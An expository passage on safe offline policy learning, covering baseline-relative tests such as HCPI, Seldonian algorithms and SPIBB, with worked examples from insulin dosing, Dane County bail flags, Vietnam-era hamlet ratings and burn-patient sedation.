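HCPI treats only a low average value as a failure. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach to harms that the user defines. Its *Seldonian* framework, of which HCPI is a special case, lets the user set several measures of harm, each with its own permitted error rate. The algorithm returns a new policy only if it passes the test for every measure.

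In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, the policy calculated insulin doses before meals, and the user defined harm as an increase in low blood glucose. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood glucose more common, even though its reward penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm proposed no such policy in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. Other gains or estimation error can outweigh a penalty in the reward, whereas the Seldonian algorithm rejects any policy that fails its test.

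*SNPL* (2025) applies the same principle to several outcomes and returns to the baseline if the lower bound for any protected outcome falls below zero. Every additional test makes a good policy harder to approve. Like any explicit limit, the Seldonian framework also misses harms the user never considered.

### Turning abstentions into baseline decisions

A candidate policy can differ from the baseline for only some patients. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies single decisions between two treatments. Its algorithm uses half of the training data to find the policy with the best estimated value, along with others that score almost as well. Each of these other policies abstains for patients where it disagrees with the top-scoring one. The algorithm uses the other half of the data to choose among them, scoring an abstention as the average result of the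 two treatments plus a bonus p. With p = 0.05, abstaining scores higher than either treatment when their average results differ by less than 0.10.

Sawarni and colleagues produce five candidate policies that can abstain, with bonuses from 0 to 0.20, and test them in order of increasing bonus. They use separate test data to estimate each candidate's value minus the baseline's, apply the Bonferroni correction, and accept the first candidate for which the lower bound on this difference is above zero. The baseline then decides for every patient on whom the chosen policy abstains.

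Their simulations used artificial patients with five characteristics, two of which determined which treatment was better. Treatment was assigned at random, with known probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. They varied the noise, the baseline's distance from the best policy and the sample size (200 to 5,000). They compared their method with two versions of HCPI and a method that tests only the policy with the best estimated value.

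The abstaining method accepted a policy worse than the baseline in at most 5% of runs. With 1,000 or more patients, it improved on the baseline more often than any of the alternatives, and its accepted policies brought the largest average gain. With 500 or fewer, testing only the policy that looked best worked better. The setting favours importance sampling because it involves only one decision and the treatment probabilities are known. The results do not show how well the method would work over a day of hourly doses.

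### A policy near the baseline is easier to test

In the earlier example, clinicians give two doses equally often at each of ten decisions. The candidate policy gives the high dose with probability α and otherwise follows the clinicians' practice. The table shows the results with 5,000 recorded patients.

| α | Largest weight | Effective sample size | Records needed to detect the gain, relative to α = 0.1 |
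|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 4,500 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 540 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 5 | 98 |

The last column assumes that the gain is proportional to α, that the test compares both policies on the same records, and that most of the noise comes from the weights. The candidate with α = 0.1 has a tenth of the full gain, but the noise shrinks even more, so the hospital needs about one hundredth as many records to detect the gain. The reduction is smaller for a test against a fixed minimum, as in HCPI, because ordinary variation between patients remains even when the candidate is almost identical to the baseline.

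Thomas and colleagues use this kind of mixture in a version of HCPI that chooses α by testing different values within the training set. In the car task, this version reduced the number of runs needed with the strict bound from 900 to 400. Part of the benefit came from the search for a candidate policy, because a candidate that must stay near the baseline is less able to overfit a small training set. Gottesman and colleagues likewise advise researchers to evaluate policies similar to the physicians' own, and to let a policy recommend more than one treatment so that more records match it.

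The test can reject a policy that is close to the baseline but worse, though it is much less useful against rare disasters. If a seizure occurs in one patient in 10,000, a test set of 4,000 patients has a 67% chance of containing no seizures. A limit on likelihood ratios still applies even when the archive contains no examples of seizures.

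## What if the existing rule left no alternatives in the data?

Many public rules give the same decision to everyone with the same recorded facts. If a court's risk score flags every arrestee with four points or more, the archive contains nobody with five points who went unflagged. The methods described so far cannot use such an archive to improve on the rule. Importance sampling would have to divide by a probability of zero. With no records of any alternative, SPIBB would copy the rule exactly, as would a quantilizer. Any change to the rule would make the KL divergence infinite. A larger archive would not help, because more cases decided under the same rule would contain no alternatives either.

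*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to improve such rules and applies it to bail decisions in Wisconsin. It addresses one-step policy learning, in which each person receives one decision and the method does not model its effect on later ones. This is simpler than sequential reinforcement learning because errors cannot build up from one decision to the next. The safety argument is the same one Petrik and colleagues use for sequences. The method compares the new rule with the old one under every plausible model, and changes the rule only if the comparison is favourable under all of them.

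### Bounding the outcomes nobody has seen

Suppose a risk score runs from 0 to 6, and the current rule flags arrestees with 4 points or more as likely to commit a violent offence before trial. Among unflagged people with 3 points, 90% commit no such offence. The records contain no cases where the judge saw no flag for someone with 4, 5 or 6 points, so the method needs an assumption to estimate what would happen. One option is *smoothness*, a limit on how quickly the outcome can change with the score. If the offence-free rate without a flag changes by at most 3 percentage points per point of score, it must lie between 87% and 93% for people with 4 points, between 84% and 96% for 5 points, and between 81% and 99% for 6 points.

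The policymaker also has to state how harmful flags and violent offences are. Suppose a flag has a harm of 1, because it can lead to detention, and a violent offence has a harm of u. Removing a flag then reduces harm by 1 but, in the worst case, increases it by u times the largest possible fall in the offence-free rate.

| Points | Offence-free rate with a flag (recorded) | Lowest possible rate without a flag | Worst-case gain from removing the flag, u = 10 | u = 20 | u = 30 |
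|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | 87% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 90% | 84% | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| 6 | 93% | 81% | −0.2 | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At u = 10, the method removes the flag for people with 4 or 5 points, which raises the threshold to 6. At u = 20, the threshold rises only to 5, and at u = 30, the old rule stays. Lowering the threshold to 3 fails at all three costs. If the same smoothness limit applies to flagged people, the rate for those with 3 points could be as low as 88%, below the 90% recorded without a flag, and the flag itself costs 1.

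### Why the old rule is the fallback

The method chooses the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the baseline, the same criterion Petrik and colleagues use. The records contain the results of the baseline's own decisions, so only the new policy's value varies between models. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline if the policies under consideration include the baseline and the plausible models include the true one. As before, this holds because keeping the baseline scores 0 under every model.

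The second condition is the one that can fail. If the offence-free rate without a flag drops by ten percentage points between scores of 3 and 4, the proposition does not apply, and we cannot detect the drop from records made under the current rule.

Recorded rates also have sampling error. The method therefore replaces each rate with a confidence interval, chosen so that all the intervals are correct together with probability 1 − α, and keeps every model that passes through them. Wider intervals admit more models, which makes it more likely that the old rule stays. With probability at least 1 − α − δ, the remaining loss satisfies

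V(baseline) − V(new) ≤ 6C(K − 1) × (R + 2√(ln((K − 1)/δ)/n)).

Here n is the number of cases, K is the number of possible decisions and C is the largest utility in absolute size. R, the *Rademacher complexity*, measures how easily the available policies can fit random noise. For the Wisconsin study's 1,891 cases, a yes-or-no flag and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is 0.48C even if R is zero. C equals the utility lost to a violent offence whenever that is at least as large as the utility lost to a flag, so the theorem would allow a loss equivalent to 48 extra violent offences per 100 arrestees. Like SPIBB's theorem at practical thresholds, this one cannot certify a policy on a dataset of this size.

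### How far the safe rule can fall short of the best one

A second theorem limits the *optimality gap*, the difference in value between the best available policy and the safe one. With unlimited data, *Supplemental Appendix to “Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation”* gives the bound as

V(best) − V(safe) ≤ u × W.

W is called the *width*. To find it, take the cases in which the best policy departs from the baseline, and calculate how much their outcomes can vary across the plausible models, as an average over the whole population. The bound follows in three steps:

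1. The safe policy's true value is at least its worst-case value, because the true model is among those considered.
2. Its worst-case value is at least the best policy's worst-case value, because the safe policy was chosen for having the highest worst case.
3. The gap is therefore at most the difference between the best policy's true value and that policy's own worst case. All plausible models agree wherever the best policy follows the baseline, so this difference is at most u × W.

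In the example above, suppose that 10% of arrestees have 4 points, 5% have 5 and 1% have 6, and that flags make no difference to anyone's behaviour. The best rule flags nobody and saves 0.16 per arrestee. At u = 10 the safe rule saves 0.15, so the gap is 0.01. At u = 30 the safe rule saves nothing, so the gap is 0.16. The width W is 0.10 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.12 + 0.01 × 0.18 = 0.0138, which gives bounds of 0.138 at u = 10 and 0.414 at u = 30. Both gaps are well below their bounds. More cases would not reduce W here, because the range comes from the smoothness assumption and not from sampling error.

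The 2021 draft of *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* gives a numerical example where the safe rule improves on the baseline by 2.5%, while the best rule would improve on it by 4.2%. The gap is about 40% of the available improvement.

With a finite dataset, the bound uses a width estimated from the data, doubles the term containing that width, and adds the sampling term from the safety theorem. Raising the confidence level makes a harmful change less likely, but it also widens the intervals, which increases the possible gap. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare this tradeoff to a hypothesis test, where a lower rate of false alarms means missing more real effects.

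Considering only the worst case can also lead to odd choices. At u = 30, removing the flag from a person with 4 points changes utility by somewhere between −0.2 and +1.6. The method keeps the flag because removing it could lower utility. A criterion called *minimax regret* would remove the flag, because the possible gain of 1.6 is larger than the possible loss of 0.2. But minimax regret does not guarantee a result at least as good as the baseline.

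### The violence flag in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a scoring system that helps judges decide whether to release an arrestee before trial. Dane County, Wisconsin, uses a version based on eight risk factors, which cover the current offence, pending charges, criminal history, past failures to appear in court and age, but not race or gender. One score rates the risk that the person will miss a court date, and another rates the risk that they will commit a new crime, each from 1 to 6. The PSA also flags a risk of new violent crime when the points from five of the factors total at least 4.

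A second set of rules turns these outputs into a recommendation. If the violence flag is present, the rules recommend cash bail and the maximum level of supervision. Otherwise, if both scores are below 5, they recommend release on a signature bond, which requires no payment in advance. The judge makes the final decision.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used a randomised trial with a single judge and 1,891 first-arrest cases. The judge saw the assessment in 948 of them, chosen at random. The scoring rule was the same throughout, so every assessment of someone with 5 points included a violence flag.

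The other 943 cases still help. For each number of points, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the share of cases with no violent offence when the judge saw the assessment and when the judge did not. The difference is the effect of showing an unflagged assessment for people with 0 to 3 points, and a flagged one for people with 4 to 6. They assumed that this effect changes smoothly with the number of points. That is more plausible than assuming that the offence rate itself changes smoothly, because offending might rise steeply with the score even if the effect of showing the judge the assessment hardly changes.

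Each smoothness limit was the largest difference in estimated effect between neighbouring scores, multiplied by a safety factor between 1 and 10. That difference was 0.016 for unflagged assessments and 0.433 for flagged ones. With a factor of 3, the effect could change by 4.8 percentage points per point of score for an unflagged assessment and by 130 for a flagged one, which is practically no restriction. The data therefore provided almost no information about flagging people with fewer than 4 points, and the method was unlikely to find a safe reason to flag more people, though it could find reasons to flag fewer.

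The overall confidence level was 80%, lower than the usual 95%. A Bonferroni correction divided the 20% error rate among the seven possible scores, so each interval had a confidence level of about 97%.

The policy with the best worst case raised the threshold from 4 points to 6, the highest score anyone in the data had. This would flag 95% fewer people. The new threshold held for every safety factor up to 10 as long as a violent offence was given at most seven times the weight of a flag. At higher weights, the threshold depended on the safety factor, and intermediate factors returned the old threshold of 4. The 2021 draft reported the new threshold for weights from 1 to 11 times that of a flag, so the published range that holds under the more cautious assumptions is narrower. In both versions, the old rule is kept if the policymaker cares mainly about preventing violence.

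In the draft, Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried changing the number of points that each risk factor contributes. Even with this larger set of possible rules, the method returned to the old rule once a violent offence was counted as five times as bad as a flag. The recommendation on cash bail or a signature bond did not change. They explain that they can learn little about any part of the system except the violence flag, partly because of how the existing rules are built and partly because some combinations of risk factors are rare. Keeping the old recommendation is therefore no evidence that it is a good one, since the method would also keep a bad rule if the data were too sparse to show a safe alternative.

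### What the new threshold depends on

The result depends first on u, the cost of a violent offence relative to that of a flag. By this measure, removing a flag is worthwhile if it raises the person's chance of a violent offence by less than 1/u, which is about 14 percentage points at u = 7 and about 9 at u = 11. A policymaker who sets u = 7 accepts one additional violent offence for every seven flags removed. Many people would put the cost of an offence much higher. But a flag can contribute to the detention of someone who is legally innocent, which also burdens that person's family and community and the county. Ben-Michael and colleagues don't choose a number because they think policymakers and the affected communities should. They also warn that the safety property reflects the utility function of whoever sets it, and does not show how people with other priorities would fare.

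The smoothness limits come from the same data as the effects. A safety factor of 1 is the smallest that the estimates allow, but the records give no evidence that 3 or even 10 is enough, since the limit has to hold for assessments that no judge has seen. The figure of 0.433 is also uncertain because it comes from the jump between 5 and 6 points. Only about one in twenty of the people flagged had 6 points, which is fewer than 100 of the 1,891 arrestees.

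The threshold analysis counts only new violent offences. Removing the flag can change the bail recommendation, which might also affect missed court dates and other crimes. A county could run the same analysis for each outcome, but a rule that is safe for one might not be safe for another.

Finally, the algorithm's output is only advice to the judge, so the estimated effects depend on how the judge used it. They were close to zero for everyone except people with 6 points, and Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest that the assessment may not have affected the judge's behaviour. If so, removing the flag would do little harm but also little good, because the saving of 1 per flag assumes that a flag has consequences. A judge who followed the flag more closely could produce larger effects in either direction.

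The method also assumes that a judge responds to an unflagged assessment in the same way whatever rule produced it. This is doubtful when a change removes 95% of flags, because a judge who knows the new threshold may pay less attention to the absence of a flag and more to the few flags that remain. A trial that randomised the threshold itself could measure this response.

### Security scores in the Vietnam War

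Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a search for the worst case gives an unlikely model as much influence as a likely one. In *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2023) weighted the models by probability instead. They applied this to the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the US military used in Vietnam to rate the security of each region from 1 (least secure) to 5. Air Force commanders consulted the ratings when choosing targets, and a rating of 1 meant the highest priority for air strikes.

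The version introduced in 1969 condensed 169 military, political and socioeconomic indicators into 20 scores, then combined these in three stages using fixed tables. For example, the table for two inputs turned scores of 2 and 3 into a 2. Two regions with identical inputs always received the same rating, so the records again contained no alternatives.

Jia and colleagues wanted to know whether information available at the time could have produced better tables. They used ratings from the last quarter of 1969, when commanders targeted 1,024 of 1,954 regions, and measures of safety, economic conditions and civic society from January 1970. Their method works as follows:

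1. Choose a prior distribution over models of how a region's outcome depends on its characteristics and its rating. The prior includes an assumption about smoothness. Update it with the records.
2. For each region and each possible rating, calculate the expected gain over the current rating and the probability that the change would make the expected outcome worse.
3. Choose the tables with the highest expected gain, on condition that the probability of a worse outcome, averaged over all regions, is at most ε.

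Keeping the current rating carries no risk under this definition, so the old tables always satisfy the condition. The calculation applies to groups of regions with the same characteristics, so it also detects some harm that a good overall average can hide.

Jia and colleagues illustrate the condition with two groups that currently receive no treatment. The estimated effect of treatment has a mean of 10 and a variance of 100 in the first group, and a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1 in the second. Treating both groups maximises the expected gain, but treatment has about a 16% chance of harming the first group and less than a 0.1% chance of harming the second. If the groups are equally large, the average risk is about 8% when both are treated and almost as high when only the first is. With ε = 5%, the method treats only the second group, although the first has ten times the expected gain. The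 worst-case method would treat neither group if its plausible models included any in which treatment was harmful.

In simulations with 50 to 500 cases, a limit of about 5% reduced the share of people in groups that the new policy harmed. It also gave a higher average value than no limit, especially when the data were scarce or noisy, because it blocked changes based on chance patterns. Those simulations included people with and without treatment. When Jia and colleagues simulated a deterministic rule that left no alternatives, a smoother prior led the method to extrapolate further and harm more groups. The prior matters here for the same reason as the smoothness limits in Dane County.

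For the Vietnam data, they first changed only the final table, which combines military, political and socioeconomic scores, and required that a better input never lower a region's rating. With ε = 10%, the new table generally rated regions as more secure. For the safety and economic outcomes, it also gave more weight to the socioeconomic score and less to the military one. They then changed the tables at all three stages. When the goal was a better economy or civic society, the weight on enemy military activity and presence fell sharply, partly offset by more weight on local self-defence forces and law enforcement.

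Higher ratings would probably have meant fewer air strikes. This agrees with an earlier study by Dell and Querubin (2018), which compared regions just above and just below the rating thresholds and found that the strikes increased insurgent activity and reduced civic engagement. Jia and colleagues took their outcome measures from that study, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Those measures also drew partly on data from the Hamlet Evaluation System, so errors in its surveys could affect both the inputs and the outcomes.

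The utility function also favours higher ratings because it includes only the regional outcome, with no penalty for sparing a region. It therefore omits any military benefit of a strike that did not appear in that region's outcomes by January 1970. In the model, a region's rating affects only that region, but insurgents who avoided strikes in one place could have moved to another. The improvement is an estimate from the model, and no region ever received a rating from the new tables.

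## How much improvement does the restriction give up?

Restricting a learned policy reduces losses below the baseline in bad cases, such as when the logged data happen to be misleading, but it gives up gains when a less restricted learner would have found a better policy. The optimality gap, the difference in performance between the restricted policy and the best possible one, overstates these lost gains because an unrestricted learner rarely finds the best possible policy either. A fair comparison measures how restricted and unrestricted learners perform when trained on the same data.

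Laroche and colleagues put losses and gains on one scale, where the baseline scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1:

score = (V(new) − V(baseline)) / (V(best) − V(baseline)).

If the baseline is worth 0.4 and the best policy 0.6, a policy worth 0.55 scores 0.75, which means it gives up a quarter of the available improvement. A policy worth 0.1 scores −1.5. The scale magnifies small losses when the baseline is nearly as good as the best policy. With a baseline worth 0.58, a policy worth 0.57 scores −0.5. Computing the score requires the value of the best policy, which researchers know only in simulations.

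### SPIBB in three simulated tasks

The 2019 SPIBB experiments compared SPIBB with the competing methods of that time. In the smallest task, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. Each move goes in the chosen direction 75% of the time, to one side or the other 20% of the time and backwards 5% of the time. With γ = 0.95, the best policy has a value of 0.6, equivalent to arriving in roughly 10 steps, and the baseline has a value of 0.4, or roughly 18 steps. The datasets contained between 10 and 10,000 runs of the baseline, and Laroche and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 100,000 times.

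Unrestricted learning beat the baseline on average but stayed well short of the optimum, and more data did not always help. Its worst 1% of runs were disastrous, sometimes even with very large datasets. The cause was actions that the baseline rarely takes. The learner avoided state-action pairs that were missing from the data because it gave them the lowest possible value, but it treated estimates based on one or two records as accurate. A larger dataset turns some missing pairs into pairs with one or two records, which may be why more data sometimes made the policy worse.

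SPIBB came close to the optimum on large datasets. Its worst 1% of runs stayed at or above the baseline, except for slight losses with a low threshold and datasets of only 10 trajectories. The variant that caps the probability of rare actions did slightly better. Here the restriction raised the mean as well as the worst results, so it gave up no improvement on average.

One competing method was also cautious but did worse than unrestricted learning, even on average. It chose the policy with the highest worst-case value, without comparing it with the baseline. The resulting policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful and the reward was reliably zero.

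Laroche and colleagues varied the baseline's quality by generating random environments and setting the baseline's value between 10% and 90% of the way from that of a policy that acts at random to that of the best policy. With the baseline at 10%, unrestricted learning was among the best methods both on average and in the worst runs. SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets but caught up on larger ones. With the baseline at 90%, the methods' averages were close together, but only SPIBB and its variant stayed near the baseline in the worst 1% of runs. Some of those runs scored around −0.5, which is a small loss in value when the baseline is this good.

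The third task was to land a simulated helicopter near a target, with continuous position and speed. The baseline was a neural network that Laroche and colleagues had stopped training early. They used datasets of 10,000 to 30,000 transitions and 300 training runs per setting. Without a restriction, the learned policy was worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs had the lowest possible result. A threshold of 1 was enough to raise the average above the baseline, but the worst 10% improved on the baseline only at thresholds of 8 or more. Tuning for the average alone could therefore have led to a threshold too low to bring the worst runs above the baseline.

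In this task, bad luck came from training as well as from the data. On one favourable dataset of 10,000 transitions, unrestricted learning averaged 1.7, compared with −0.5 across datasets of that size. Even on that dataset, the policy varied greatly with the network's random starting values and the order in which training drew the records.

### When pessimism is the right response

These results leave open whether caution is the best response to thin data in general. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied the question for a single choice among several options, each with a fixed number of records n. They compared rules that pick the option with the highest

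average recorded result + α/√n.

A negative α makes the rule pessimistic about options with few records, a positive α makes it optimistic, and α = 0 leaves the averages unadjusted. This pessimism isn't defined in terms of a baseline, but when the baseline produced the records, its common actions get the smallest penalties, so a pessimistic rule tends to choose them.

Suppose a familiar dose has so many records that we know its value, 0.5, almost exactly, while a new dose has only four records. Individual results have a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the expected loss relative to always choosing the better dose.

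| Rule | New dose is worth 0.9 | New dose is worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, α = −2 | 0.35 | 0.001 |
| Neutral, α = 0 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Optimistic, α = 2 | 0.001 | 0.35 |

The pessimistic rule almost never adopts a bad new dose, but it misses a good one 88% of the time. Xiao and colleagues proved that all three kinds of rule are nearly optimal if we judge each by the problem on which it does worst. Each rule's worst loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records for the least-recorded option. The neutral rule's worst loss in the table is about a quarter of the others', but the theorem doesn't capture this difference because it ignores constant and logarithmic factors.

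They also proved that, even with unlimited data, any rule can have a loss arbitrarily many times that of another reasonable rule on some problem. In the proof's example, both losses shrink towards zero as the data grow, so a large ratio need not mean a large loss.

The argument for pessimism therefore depends on which problems are likely. If five of ten options, chosen at random, are well recorded and the other five have one record each, pessimism has the better guarantee with probability at least 251/252, because optimism can have the better one only if the well-recorded options are exactly the five worst. With two options, one of them well recorded, each approach does better half the time.

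The argument that bounded the optimality gap for bail rules also bounds the loss from pessimism. Suppose each option's estimated value is within a known margin b of its true value, where b can differ between options. A rule that picks the option with the highest estimate minus b then loses at most twice the best option's margin. If b = 2/√n for an option with n records, the loss is at most 0.13 when the best dose has 1,000 records. With four records the limit is 2, which is useless for values between 0 and 1. Pessimism therefore loses little where clinicians already give the best dose fairly often, even if they also give bad ones. It can lose a lot where they hardly ever give it, which fits SPIBB's slow progress from a poor baseline. This theory covers only single decisions. In a sequence of decisions, the records must also cover the states that the best policy would reach.

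### What learning gains over imitation

Imitating the recorded behaviour is the strictest restriction, since it gives up any deliberate improvement. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) examines when offline reinforcement learning does better than imitation. The analysis assumes that the total discounted reward of a run is at most 1, as in tasks that either succeed or fail.

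Their comparison uses a number C, the largest ratio between the share of time the best policy spends on a state-action pair and that pair's share of the records. If the best policy produced the records, C = 1. With H = 1/(1−γ), S states and n recorded transitions, and leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the loss relative to the best policy is at most

- (C − 1)H/2 + SH/n for imitation
- √(CSH/n) + CSH/n for a pessimistic version of offline reinforcement learning.

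For 25 states, γ = 0.95 and 100,000 transitions, the formulas give these figures:

| | C = 1 | C = 1.01 | C = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.005 | 0.105 | 1.005 |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.080 |

Imitation has the better bound only when C is below about 1.007. Above that, its bound stops falling with more data, because the extra data only lets it copy the recorded mistakes more exactly. The bounds are upper limits that omit some factors, so they do not show which method would do better on a particular dataset. They also require the dataset to include everything the best policy does, since otherwise C is infinite.

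When C is exactly 1, Kumar and colleagues show that no method can improve on imitation's bound by more than a logarithmic factor without further assumptions. The remaining loss comes from states missing from the records, where the recorded rewards are no help. But even with near-expert data, offline learning can do better than imitation if the starting states change, for example because a hospital begins to admit sicker patients. It can also do better if only a few states are *critical*, meaning that few actions there lead to a good result. A robot can cross a wide room by many routes but has to steer precisely through a narrow doorway. Offline learning can use the rewards to find routes that are good enough, whereas imitation tries to reproduce the expert's exact choice everywhere.

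The largest gains came from imperfect data. In three simulated grasping tasks, a policy that imitated a scripted expert succeeded in 15%, 17% and 33% of attempts. CQL, trained on the same amount of data from a noisy version of the expert, succeeded in 86%, 90% and 92%. CQL learned from the failed attempts what to avoid and how to recover. A robot laboratory can easily produce such failures in simulation, but a hospital cannot make deliberate errors to improve its data and has to rely on disagreements and mistakes that have already happened. If its staff all follow one chart closely, there may be little to learn from.

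### An estimate from sedation records

Outside simulations, researchers don't know the value of the best policy, so they can only estimate how much improvement a restriction gives up. *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned policies for dosing the sedative propofol and the anaesthetic ketamine, using records of 614 procedures on burn patients aged 65 or over.

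Both policies were trained with CQL. One also had hard limits on each dose and on how quickly the dose could change, and it gave no recommendation in the 7.3% of decisions where its confidence was low. The estimated returns below are relative to a model that imitates the clinicians, and each range spans the estimates from four off-policy evaluation methods.

| | Imitation of clinicians | CQL without hard limits | CQL with hard limits |
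|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated return | 1.00 | 1.18–1.21 | 1.24–1.29 |
| Time with blood pressure in range | 62.3% | 69.4% | 71.8% |
| Unsafe actions | 6.8% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Violations of hard limits | not reported | 4.2% | 0.0% |

Yuan and colleagues write in their discussion that the policy without hard limits had slightly higher estimated returns. Their results table shows the opposite for all four methods. With importance sampling, for example, the estimate is 1.214 without the limits and 1.289 with them. The limits reduced estimated return slightly if the text is right, but not if the table is right.

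The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of staying close to a baseline, because the policy that Yuan and colleagues call unconstrained still had CQL's penalty on unrecorded actions. The two policies differed mainly in the hard limits. The figure of 0.0% follows from the design, because the software reduces any dose above the limit before recommending it.

All these figures are estimates, and no patient received treatment under either policy. The blood-pressure results come from a learned model of patients. Clinicians tended to give ketamine to patients with less inflammation, which could make it look more effective than it is. Yuan and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences like this but acknowledge that unrecorded ones may remain. The four evaluation methods agree, but this offers limited reassurance because they all rely on the same records.

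### Tuning the restriction without trials

Each method has a setting that controls how far the policy can move from the baseline, such as SPIBB's threshold N or the weight β on a KL penalty. In a simulation, researchers can try several settings and measure the true value of each resulting policy. A hospital has to compare estimates of these values, which are least reliable for the loosest settings.

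In the earlier example, three policies with increasing freedom had effective sample sizes of 4,500, 540 and 5. Suppose that their true values are equal, their errors are independent and individual results have a standard deviation of 1. The freest policy then has the highest estimate in about 48% of archives, and in those cases its estimate is too high by 0.37 on average. Even if its true value is 0.2 lower than the others', it still has the highest estimate about 31% of the time. Choosing the setting with the highest estimate therefore brings back the optimizer's curse that the restriction was meant to weaken.

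The useful range of a penalty can be narrow. One competitor in SPIBB's experiments subtracted κ/√n from the reward of any action recorded n times in a state. On the grid, κ = 0.003 gave one of the two best averages, but at 0.002 the method behaved like unrestricted learning, and at 0.004 the penalty was too large for it to approach the goal. According to the theory behind the method, κ should be about 100 for this task, more than 30,000 times the value that worked. In the random environments, κ = 0.003 led to losses when the baseline was good or the dataset was small. For the helicopter, the method fell short of the baseline at every κ between 0.001 and 0.1.

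Laroche and colleagues had to tune high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI) in a similar way, and found that a test at only 10% confidence gave the best compromise between average and worst results. They could tell because they knew the true values. A hospital that insisted on 95% confidence would have kept the baseline more often and given up more of the improvement.

SPIBB was less sensitive to its threshold. Raising the threshold to 20 made the policy more conservative, but the policy still came close to the optimum on large datasets. By contrast, TD3+BC had a narrow useful range in the tests by Choi and colleagues. No combination of task and setting scored below 20 at step sizes up to T = 1.5, but 54% did at larger step sizes.

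Some tuning is possible from records alone. Kumar and colleagues tracked CQL's value estimates during training. They took extremely negative estimates as a sign of overfitting and simplified the network in response. On 11 tasks with expert data, untuned CQL beat imitation on only one. Tuned CQL had a higher average than imitation on eight, though some of the differences were small and each average came from three training runs. On one large maze, tuned CQL still never reached the goal. Kumar and colleagues say their procedure does not solve every tuning problem. It detects faults in training, but a hospital also has to decide how much risk to accept.

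### Updating in stages

A hospital might recover some of the improvement it gave up in stages, by adopting a small change, collecting new records under it, and using the changed policy as the baseline for the next update.

The three-dose example shows the attraction of taking small steps and collecting new records between them. Dose 3 had an estimated value of 0.90, based on three records, and a KL penalty with β = 1 raised its share from 10% to 14%. About 28 of the next 200 patients would receive it. If its true value is −1, the average over all 31 records falls to about −0.8, and the next update moves away from the dose. One large step with β = 0.1 would have given it to about 166 of the 200. The benefit depends on the new records, because ten small steps with unchanged estimates would lead to the same policy as the large one. Collecting those records makes the process a slow and limited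 form of learning by trial, so it is no longer purely offline.

However, the losses allowed at each update can add up. If each policy may be worse than its predecessor by ζ, the policy after k updates may be kζ below the original. In the 5 × 5 grid, where the baseline value is 0.4, ten updates that each stay within a margin of 0.02 could lower the value to 0.2. The probability that at least one update breaks its margin can also rise to kδ. Limits on likelihood ratios multiply, so a factor of 2 per update allows a factor of 1,024 after ten updates.

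Such a decline is unlikely if most updates are real improvements and their errors are independent. Suppose that each accepted update has a 90% chance of gaining 0.05 and otherwise loses 0.1. Ten updates then gain 0.35 on average and end below the starting point only about 1.3% of the time. If the reward omits a harm, the errors will not be independent, because every update may increase that harm and none of the tests would detect it.

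A hospital could divide the original margin ζ among its updates, so that each of ten updates would get ζ/10. The number of records that SPIBB's theorem requires grows with 1/ζ², so each update would need 100 times as many records for every pair it changes. The hospital could instead keep testing each candidate against the original baseline, so the permitted loss does not grow. But the records from that baseline get older, and the new ones come from policies increasingly unlike it.

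Choi and colleagues used the same records for every step in their chains of improvement steps, so the chains do not test this process. With one fixed set of value estimates, their bound includes the estimation error only at the start and end of the chain, while errors from solving each step imperfectly add up. If a hospital estimated the values again at every stage, the estimation errors could add up too.

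Updating the policy in stages also doesn't introduce actions that nobody has tried. Ten updates can greatly change how a policy chooses among the doses that clinicians already use. But if the baseline never gives a certain dose, neither SPIBB nor a policy with a KL penalty will give it after any number of updates.

Some methods even reduce the range of actions on record. SPIBB keeps giving a rare dose as often as the baseline did, so records of the dose accumulate and their number may eventually pass the threshold. The variant that caps rare actions can drop the dose after three unlucky patients and then never collect more data on it. For this reason, Laroche and colleagues mention that the variant's advantage may not hold under repeated updating. Ordinary SPIBB can also lose a common dose if the hospital uses only the newest records. Once the policy stops giving that dose, its count falls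 to zero, and SPIBB copies the new baseline's probability of zero. Keeping the old records avoids this, but SPIBB's safety theorem then does not apply directly, because it assumes that the current baseline produced all the data.

### Forgone benefit when current practice is poor

The safety criterion limits only losses below the baseline and does not penalize missed improvements. A critic can object that missed improvements also harm patients. Suppose that 10% of patients die under current practice and 8% would die under a new policy. If a hospital treats 5,000 patients under current practice while it waits for stronger evidence, about 100 more of them die than would have under the new policy, even though the criterion counts current practice as safe.

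Defenders of the restriction can reply that the 8% is an estimate, which the optimizer's curse has probably made too favourable, while the hospital knows the 10% from experience. The hospital can also adopt the policy later if better evidence appears, though patients treated before then would miss any benefit.

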